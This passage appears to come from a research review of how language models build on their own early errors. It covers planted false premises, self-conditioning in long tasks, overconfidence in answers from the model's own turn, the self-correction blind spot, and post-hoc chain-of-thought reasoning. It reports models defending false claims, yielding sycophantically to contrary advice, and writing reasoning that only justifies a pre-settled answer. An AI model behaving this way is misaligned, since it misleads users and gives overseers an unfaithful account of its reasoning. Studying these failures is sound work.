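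Seed-1.6 and Kimi K2.5 mostly resisted the false premise, while Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only about one in ten of the fifth questions correctly. The recovery on the last question resembles the rejections in Zhang and colleagues' new sessions, since the models could still use the image when the user directed them to it. But the instruction to look again is also a hint that something is wrong. The questions also differ in difficulty. Even before the user had said anything false, every model did worse on the second question than on the first. Sycophancy could contribute too, because the user introduces the error.

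An earlier benchmark, *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), put generated hallucinations into the conversation, and the performance of open-source models fell by at least 31%.

*PHRBENCH* (2026) is the broadest recent test of text models. It adds either a true or a false statement to 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with a false statement than with a true one. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. True statements may have helped the models, so the gap could overstate the harm from false ones.

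The benchmark also records whether a model corrects the false statement. In 11 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of responses both corrected it and reached the right answer. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did so in 24.91% of responses. Larger models within a family corrected false statements more often but also tended to lose more accuracy. But stronger models have more accuracy to lose. GPT-5.2 lost about 27% of its right answers, while GLM-4-9B, a much weaker model, lost about 31%.

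These results show that models from 2025 still build on false statements in their context. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results do not measure how often those models invent the first falsehood and then support it with claims they would otherwise reject.

False claims can also become harder to catch as they pass from one model to another. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested a chain of AI agents, each using the previous one's output. GPT-4o's ability to detect a false claim fell by 21.1 percentage points over four stages, as the claim changed from a bare number that the model could check into part of a polished conclusion. Using the same checking tools between stages instead of only at the end lowered the survival rate of false claims by 42.2 percentage points.

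## Does the first error cause the later ones?

False claims tend to come in runs, as Chakrabarti found in long factual answers from Qwen3 models. This pattern alone doesn't show that one error causes the next. A model with little information about an obscure composer will probably get the composer's birthplace, teachers and works wrong, whichever it writes first. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the early error, keep the question the same and see what the model writes next.

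### Exposure bias

Exposure bias, the mismatch between training on correct text and continuing from one's own, is one reason to expect a causal link. For an existing text $x^*_1, x^*_2, \ldots$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(x^*_t \mid x^*_{<t})$$

where $x^*_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. In use, the model's own tokens $\hat{x}_{<t}$ take the place of $x^*_{<t}$, and its predictions may be worse after a wrong one.

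If the first error causes the later ones, adding errors to a model's earlier text should cause more errors later, and repairing them should prevent some. But a model with no exposure bias could behave the same way. A person who has wrongly written that 9677 is not prime will often go on to name factors, so a model that predicted human writing perfectly would do so too. Exposure bias is easier to distinguish from accurate prediction of human writing when the errors do not support each other. False factors support the claim that 9677 is not prime, but a mistake in one sum gives a writer no reason to get the next sum wrong.

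Sadi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tianxing He and others in which models partly recovered from errors the researchers had inserted.

### The compounding argument

A popular argument holds that even a small chance of error at each step makes a long answer likely to go wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and its chance of completing 1,000 is about 0.004%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" in a 2023 debate.

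Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out two assumptions behind this kind of calculation. Each step has the same accuracy $p$, whatever happened before, and the model never corrects itself. The number of steps that a model can complete with a success rate of $s$ is then

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Although compounding errors make long tasks look hopeless, a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693.

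Neither assumption holds for real models. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps in the long run, but half of the steps right after an error are also wrong. Because the errors cluster, the chance of an error after a correct step is only about 0.5%, and the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is about 60%, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

Recovery from errors changes the result even more. Suppose a model's working answer has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a wrong answer has a 20% chance of being corrected at each step. The probability that the answer is right then levels off at $0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01)$, or about 95%, however long the task. A 1% error rate is therefore little help in predicting the accuracy of long answers unless we also know what happens after an error.

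### Replacing the first wrong fact

In an experiment separate from their comparison of Pythia and Mamba, Sadi and colleagues changed the first wrong fact in a model's answer and let the model continue. They asked three post-trained models 200 short but difficult factual questions from SimpleQA. From the 600 replies, they kept 111 in which the model stated a wrong fact and then based at least one further claim on it.

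One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. The answer is Ichisuke Fujioka, but GPT-OSS-120B named another engineer, then added an employer and a city where the engineer had supposedly demonstrated the lamp. The researchers cut the reply off at the wrong name, replaced that name with either "Ichisuke Fujioka" or a different wrong name, "Shoichi Tanaka", and had the model continue from there. Two annotators counted the errors after the replaced name without knowing which version they were reading.

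The table shows how many answers contained a later error, leaving out five in which the model refused to continue from the correct fact.

| Model | Answers | Later error in original | Later error after correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-2-7B | 69 | 94.2% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 100% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18 | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| All three | 106 | 92.5% | 48.1% |

The average number of later errors also fell, from 1.70 to 0.75 per answer. The median continuation was 29 words in the original replies and 28 after the correct fact, so shorter continuations do not explain the drop.

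Later errors were about as common after a different wrong fact as after the correct one. Among the 97 items where the model continued from both, 45.4% of answers had a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the new wrong fact, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). When the researchers asked the questions again in a new session, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly.

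These results fit better with a simple effect of commitment, in which a model elaborates on whatever it has just written, than with the idea that the models knew the truth but could not use it after committing to a falsehood. The second explanation does not fit because it predicts that the models would answer correctly in a new session and that the correct fact would help more than another wrong one. Under the simpler explanation, a false name leads to a false employer and a false city, and the models did not correct themselves in any of the 111 original replies.

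The fall from 92.5% to 48.1% may overstate even this effect. The researchers selected replies in which the model had built on its error, so nearly all of the originals would contain later errors. Almost any change that made the model write a new continuation would probably have lowered that rate. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some later claims may have been independent fabrications that happened to appear less often after a new name. A fairer baseline would include every reply with a wrong first fact, whether or not the model built on it.

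The experiment also could not have found much suppressed knowledge, because the models knew almost none of the answers to these questions. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found many false claims that GPT-4 rejected when asked separately. The repair still needs to be tested on questions that each model answers correctly in a new session. Errors on such questions are hard to collect. Sadi and colleagues first tried questions they had written themselves and got at most one usable error. Researchers could instead prefill a wrong answer to a question the model can answer, then compare the continuation with one that follows the correct answer.

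### Past errors in long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested errors that do not support each other. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model added the word's number to a running total and reported the result without written reasoning. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

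Longer contexts are harder for models to use, whatever they contain. To separate the effect of length from that of past errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A reply counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy fell as the share of past errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also did worse after a history with errors. Since the researchers inserted the errors, the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the link between past and later errors. Consistency with earlier answers cannot explain it either, because a model can continue from a wrong total without making a second mistake.

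The scoring would mark a model wrong if it returned to the true total, but that probably happened rarely. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not reliably add more than six of the dictionary's numbers in one turn, let alone a hundred.

Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model continues the pattern in its context, much as it would follow worked examples from a user, so mistakes in the context are likely to be followed by more mistakes. This differs from exposure bias in that the model may be predicting the text well, since records full of errors probably do continue with errors.

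Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own output. Researchers have long proposed such training as a remedy for exposure bias. It may also be because the models worked on each turn afresh, without referring to their earlier answers in their reasoning. Removing earlier turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, which gives the second explanation some support. Telling the models without reasoning to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

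### Early answers in conversations

In a conversation, a model can commit to an answer before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting has to change its answer to five.

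Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average when the user gave the instruction in pieces over several messages than when the user gave it all at once. Putting the same pieces into one bulleted message lowered scores by only about 5%, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Most of the 39% drop came from inconsistency. The gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled, while its best attempts got only 16% worse.

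On coding and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that early attempts contain wrong assumptions that the models fail to drop. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction, possibly because they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. But the researchers did not control when the models answered, so the tasks they answered early may have been harder.

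A better comparison comes from conversations in which the user restated everything in a final message. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received the same information with no conversation before it. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 with the earlier conversation and 84.4 without it. The earlier conversation lowered both models' scores, but either their own replies or the extra text could have caused the drop.

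Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They held similar conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating the word to match the length of the original replies raised the score by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word was used once, so the shorter context was not the main reason for the improvement.

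On tasks with a right or wrong result, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Some of these changes are probably random, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. But random variation alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the 108 extra changes from failure to success suggest that the replacement had a real effect.

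Replacing the five models' earlier replies recovered only roughly a seventh of the loss in these conversations, where they scored about 0.19 lower on average than with complete instructions. Earlier replies can also contain useful work. Replacing them raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but lowered scores by 0.133 on coding tasks.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with a complete instruction. Among the 157 conversations scored as right or wrong, 48.4% had at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. Some of these successes may be due to chance, because the researchers started from failures and tried about six replacements in each conversation. A reply's position had little to do with its effect, so the model's first reply does not seem much more harmful than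 later ones.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that removing a model's earlier replies partly restored its performance in mathematics conversations. It reports that in real conversations more generally, models often did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one.

### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models are a natural comparison because they can write in any order. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. At each step, the model predicts all the blanks and keeps the predictions it is most confident about, so it can write the end of a sentence before the beginning. In the standard method, however, the model can't delete a token once it has filled it in, just as in autoregressive generation. The comparison therefore helps separate the effect of writing order from the effect of being unable to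 delete.

*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) provides the best evidence that order matters. When prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning rather than after it, accuracy fell by up to 67% in autoregressive models but by no more than 14% in diffusion models. A diffusion model can settle its reasoning before its answer, even if the answer comes first in the text.

The same freedom allows a diffusion model to settle its answer too early. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on competition mathematics problems, with space for 512 tokens. In 73.9% of responses, the model fixed its final answer before it had filled in half of the reasoning that appears above it. Making the model generate text roughly from left to right raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points.

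Yeom and colleagues tested whether the early answer itself did harm. They turned 640 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with a reserved position for the answer. In one condition, they kept that position blank until about halfway through generation. In the other, they delayed a reasoning token that the model would have filled in at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | Accuracy, no delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
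|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a reasoning token did. But the reserved position made the models answer unusually early, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary writing.

Earlier reasoning can also keep a model from changing its answer. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, gave three diffusion models 150 multiple-choice questions but supplied the evidence only after the models had filled in part of their responses. They then erased either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning, and the models filled in the blanks again. With correct evidence, accuracy was 55.6% after erasing only the answer and 96.7% after erasing both. When they erased both but supplied no useful evidence, accuracy was only 33.6%,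 so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain.

Liao and Li also swapped in reasoning that the same model had written from opposite evidence. This moved answers toward that reasoning's conclusion by 28.3 points more than the same tokens did in shuffled order, so the content of the reasoning mattered. The effect of erasing the reasoning varied by model. With short written answers instead of multiple choice, erasing both parts had an advantage of 46 points for LLaDA and 63 for the related iLLaDA, but only 1 point for Dream.

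Diffusion models do not make fewer factual errors overall. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared Dream-7B, a diffusion model, with Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model it was initialized from. On precise factual questions, the hallucination rate was 92.5% for Dream and 89.1% for Qwen. Guo and Tan argue that snowballing takes a new form in diffusion models, because early errors become fixed and distort the rest of the text. But they measured total errors and did not test whether one error caused another.

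Diffusion models also allow a more direct test of exposure bias. At each step, LLaDA-8B predicts a new token for every position, including those it has already filled in, but the standard method ignores the new predictions for filled positions. In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined these predictions where the model had confidently filled in a wrong token. It predicted the same wrong token again 70.1% of the time and the right one 9.2% of the time.

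The researchers then briefly trained the model on texts that contained some of its own guesses, including wrong ones, with the original text as the target. Afterwards, the model repeated its wrong tokens 17.0% of the time and found the right ones 50.2% of the time. This test covers single tokens, so the same training might not stop a model from defending a false claim over several sentences. But the training also improved whole answers. When the model could revise tokens it had already filled in, its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 48.0% to 68.3%. After the same amount of ordinary training, without the model's own guesses, accuracy was 46.2%.

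## Do models keep an answer because it is their own?

Sadi and colleagues' repair experiment changed what a model had written. Researchers can also keep the text the same and change who appears to have written it. If a model sticks to an early answer only because the answer is in its context, changing the apparent author should not affect whether it keeps the answer.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

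In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

The test has two turns. In the first, the model picks one of two options, and the researchers calculate its confidence from the options' probabilities. In the second, the model sees the question again and gives a final answer. The conversation either shows its first answer or replaces it with "xx". The user also passes on advice from a fictional second language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. Because the researchers made up the advice, they could have it agree with the first answer, contradict it or give no answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered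 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

Across all conditions, Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, the model never switched when its first answer was visible and switched about 12% of the time when it was hidden, a rate inferred from the averages.

Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, the model's average confidence was almost exactly that of an ideal estimator. The extra confidence was unjustified, because the same network had produced the answer from the same question, and seeing it added no new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to favour an option because they have already chosen it.

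When the first answer is hidden, some switches are just a second random draw rather than a change of mind, because the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.8 would pick different options in two independent draws 32% of the time. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses the switch rate expected from independent draws as a baseline. On moral questions, models switched away from an answer in their own turn far less often than this baseline, so the earlier answer did make them less likely to switch. But when the researchers planted an answer that the model rarely gave, it often went back to its usual answer after mild pressure, almost regardless of what the user wrote, so a switch can also be a return to the model's normal preference.

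### Copying, context or ownership?

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the bias. One is that the model copies a visible answer without considering the question again. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes showed it the wrong number as its own answer. The model abandoned the wrong number 74.5% of the time but a correct one only 8.8% of the time, so it must have been reading the question. This does not rule out copying on harder questions, where a wrong answer is less obvious. Even on this easy task, the model kept the wrong number about a quarter of the time, averaged over all kinds of advice.

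Another possibility is that models give more weight to text in the context than to facts learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the evidence and the model's earlier answer were in the context. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible, a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the main experiment. Kumaran and colleagues describe the gap as significantly smaller in one place and not significantly different in another, but most of the bias remained.

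Finally, they told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model switched answers in 31.3% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

Gemma gave weight to its own earlier answer but none to another model's. A rational estimator would do the reverse, because a model's own earlier answer shares all the errors of its current estimate and so adds no new information. Another model's answer adds some, because its errors are partly independent.

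However, the altered prompt also included a remark that the other model's accuracy was unknown, just before introducing an adviser with a stated accuracy. This may have led Gemma to dismiss the first answer. Adding the same remark about Gemma's own answer would have made a better control.

### Too much weight on contrary advice

The same models that clung to a visible answer also gave in too easily when someone contradicted them. Suppose a model has confidence $c$ in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence as

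$$c' = \frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

Under Bayes' rule, a model with a confidence of 0.80 that receives contrary advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should drop to 0.63 and keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes, which would lower a confidence of 0.80 to about 0.37 and make the model switch answers. Supportive advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as the rule prescribes.

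The researchers calculated this ratio for each trial, so trials where Bayes' rule allows hardly any change could inflate it. The model's switching points avoid this problem. By the formula, a model should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma usually switched when its confidence was below 0.96 for an adviser with 70% accuracy and below 0.92 for one with 60%. For an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance on a question with two options, it usually switched when its confidence was below 0.77.

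The true error is probably larger. The prompt told Gemma that the adviser had learned from the same dataset, so the two were likely to share mistakes, which makes the advice less valuable than the formula assumes. Sycophancy may contribute, but Kumaran and colleagues argue that it should also make a model overrate advice that agrees with the model's answer.

Three other models showed both tendencies, although the researchers could not measure o1-preview's confidence:

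| Model | Fewer switches when first answer is visible | Switches after contrary advice, answer hidden | Switches after contrary advice, answer visible | Confidence shift relative to Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% | – |

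Without advice, GPT-4o switched answers in 0.7% of cases when it could see its answer and 35.2% when it could not. After contrary advice, seeing the answer made almost no difference. A fifth model, a small DeepSeek chat model, switched more often after advice that agreed with its answer than after advice that disagreed, so the researchers did not analyse it further.

The two errors can partly cancel. When Gemma 3 12B was shown both its own answer and contrary advice, its final confidence was only 0.09 too high on average, while GPT-4o's was 0.25 too low. A model that seems to respond sensibly to criticism may have two opposite biases of similar size.

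### The same answer in a different turn

Whereas Kumaran and colleagues changed how an answer was described, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) changed where the answer appeared in the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, they put each option from four-option multiple-choice questions either in the model's turn or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be right.

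Six open post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn. The average difference was between 15.8 and 26.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points. The researchers tested every option, including ones the model would never have picked, so placing an answer in the model's turn is enough to produce the effect, even if the model didn't choose it.

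At least one version of the test also varied the wording, using "your answer" when the answer was in the model's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's message. Some of the extra confidence could come from this difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking how confident it is. This reduces overconfidence but does not remove it. Only one of four options can be right, so the model's confidence ratings for the four should add up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315% when the answer was in the model's turn, and 135% to 243% when it was in the user's message.

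Higher stated confidence may also be a poor sign that a model's answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher rating only 51% to 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. The higher ratings for answers in a model's own turn may therefore reflect a tendency to stand by them.

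Newer models also treat an earlier answer differently depending on whether it appears in the user's turn or their own. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Claude model and GPT-5.5 were given a document that contradicted their earlier answer. When the user reported that answer, the Claude model followed the document in 94.2% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 98.2%. When the answer was in the model's own turn, the rates were 85.1% and 84.0%. Telling a model what it said earlier is thus a weaker test of commitment than placing the answer in its own turn.

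Simply describing a position as the model's own can still increase its influence. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, planted positions on moral dilemmas and attributed them to the model's earlier answer, the user or another AI. Models were generally more influenced by positions presented as their own earlier judgments.

In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models received an argument against an answer they had given. All seven were more likely to switch answers when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, with an average increase of 7.1 percentage points. Attributing text to a model seems to give that text more influence over the model, even when the text criticizes the model's answer.

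### The self-correction blind spot

If a model favors answers from its own turn, it should be worse at finding mistakes there than in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's turn. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer was 3. The model corrected the answer when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own turn, the model stopped without correcting it.

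Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in own turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user's turn})}$$

Each probability is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 20% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%. A blind spot of zero means that the model recovers equally often in both positions, and a negative one means that it recovers more often from errors in its own turn. Because the measure is a ratio, a weak model that recovers from 8% of errors in the user's turn and 2% in its own also has a blind spot of 75%.

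The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. The benchmark has three parts: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder solutions with real mistakes made by language models. The table shows the 14 models' average accuracy. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error and let the model continue.

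| Questions | Error in user's turn | Error in own turn | Error in own turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning switched off, recovered from 0.4%. Among closed models that allowed prefilling, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

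Tsui acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of who made an error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. After an error in the user's message, the model begins a new turn and has to write something, so it may solve the problem afresh. It can simply stop after an error in its own turn. Yang and Jia found that Llama took back certain wrong answers more than twice as often when they added just the word "is" to keep it writing, so stopping early could explain part of the blind spot.

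Planted errors also tend to be easier to catch than a model's own. Tsui took uncorrected mistakes that three small Llama and Qwen models had made in mathematics and factual answers, and put them in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They had the ability to correct these errors the first time but had not used it, while the other 90% or so may have been beyond them. The 64.5% figure therefore measures how strongly position affects the correction of errors that a model can recognise, and most errors in ordinary use may not be of that kind.

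In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 rejected far more of its own false claims, but those claims were easy to check, and the researchers asked about each one separately instead of showing the model its whole answer.

### Where the blind spot comes from and how to reduce it

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows anyone correcting themselves. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five datasets for training models to follow instructions, at least three-quarters of the examples contained none of these words. Two large collections of reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170 of these words per example, although a smaller one, s1K-1.1, had a median of zero. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so counts per example exaggerate the difference.

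A training experiment gives better evidence of a cause. Tsui used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and the average blind spot fell by 76%. On school mathematics, the share of errors in its own turn that the model recovered from rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than better arithmetic.

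The 76% reduction in the blind spot partly reflects poorer recovery from errors in the user's turn, which also shrinks the blind spot. On school mathematics, that recovery rate fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Tsui attributes a large share of the improvement to the corrections in the traces, but other features of the data may have helped.

Adding "Wait" needs no training and reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. All three words both keep the model writing and hint at a problem, and comparing them with a neutral word would separate the two effects. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

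Tsui then looked for the difference inside the network by recording the model's activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two is a direction in activation space, which Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. Subtracting it while the model processes an error in its own turn shifts the activations toward those for a user's error.

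On school mathematics, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, compared with 65.2% when the error really was in the user's turn. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 19.0% to 60.8%, compared with 89.5%. Random directions of the same size had little effect on these questions. The direction also worked on the harder mathematics problems, although Tsui had calculated it from the school ones. At the strongest setting, Llama occasionally opened a new turn before correcting the error, as if the user had written the preceding text.

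"Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so a model can start correcting itself for at least two reasons: the error looks like someone else's, or the text has already begun to express doubt.

Tsui suggests that systems with several AI agents could exploit the first of these by passing one agent's output to another as a user's message. The benefit would probably be modest, at least for small models, which caught few of their own natural errors even when those errors appeared to come from a user.

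### Turns and the two explanations

In its simplest form, autoregressive commitment means that a claim shapes later text because it is in the context. These experiments rule this out as a full explanation. The same words influence a model more when they are in its own turn, and in Kumaran and colleagues' test that influence disappeared when the user attributed the words to another model.

But a more careful version is still possible, because the context also includes the markers of whose turn it is and the user's statement that another model gave the answer. A model could learn from ordinary writing to treat identical words differently depending on these cues, because people often contradict one another but seldom contradict the sentence they have just written. The instruction data that Tsui examined would reinforce this pattern because it contains polished answers and few corrections. The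 fine-tuning result shows that other data can weaken it.

The results fit poorly with the idea that an early answer is just another anchor. The number on the wheel of fortune influenced people even though they hadn't come up with it, whereas Gemma ignored a visible answer once it seemed to come from another model. Choice-supportive bias is a closer human parallel. Kumaran and colleagues go further and explain the models' behaviour by a drive for self-consistency. Their experiments show that models treat an answer differently depending on whose it appears to be, but a pattern learned from text could explain this without any such drive.

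An earlier answer also affects answers to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", and measured the effect on a different one, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?". The measure is the change in the log-odds of "yes":

$$\kappa = \ell(\text{second question} \mid \text{first answer Yes}) - \ell(\text{second question} \mid \text{first answer No})$$

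Here $\ell$ is the log-odds that the model answers "yes" to the second question. If the probability of "yes" is 0.6 after a first "Yes" and 0.4 after a first "No", $\kappa$ is about 0.81. A positive $\kappa$ means that a first "Yes" makes a second "yes" more likely than a first "No" does.

In all 22 open models tested, removing a single direction from the activations left at most 17% of the first answer's effect on the second. Removing a random direction left at least 75% of it in the 19 instruction-tuned models. The effect therefore depends largely on one direction that researchers can find and remove. But in the main version of the test, the model answered as a randomly selected adult taking a survey, so the first answer is fair evidence about that person's opinions and some consistency between the two answers is reasonable. The measure also compares "Yes" with "No" in the model's own turn,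 so it cannot by itself show that ownership matters.

How a model uses this trace can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. In one version of Qwen3-4B, changing only the system prompt reversed the direction in which the attention heads used the trace, so the same earlier "Yes" can push a later answer toward agreement under one set of instructions and away from it under another.

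## Does reasoning before answering prevent early commitment?

Zhang and colleagues eliminated most of GPT-4's errors by having it think step by step. A model that reasons first has no written answer to justify. But it may already have settled on an answer internally, which researchers call a pre-committed answer, and its reasoning could merely justify that. The evidence so far suggests that pre-committed answers are common when ordinary chat models answer easy questions, and much rarer when reasoning models answer hard ones.

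Researchers look for early commitment by using probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations, and steering to test whether changing those activations changes the answer. They also cut the reasoning off at different points and make the model answer immediately. If these forced answers stop changing after the halfway point, the second half of the reasoning probably had little effect on the result.

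### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything. From 500 training questions per task, they calculated a direction:

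$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the average activation on questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ is the average on those it answered "no". The more closely a new question's activations align with $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The AUC is the probability that a random question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it will answer "no", so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

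The researchers also replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or misleading reasoning that implied the opposite answer, and measured how often the final answer changed. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over the five models, and the other columns give the range.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, misleading reasoning |
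|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4% / 79.6% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8% / 85.6% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports claims | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2% / 81.5% | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6% / 78.2% | 0–20% | 18–40% |

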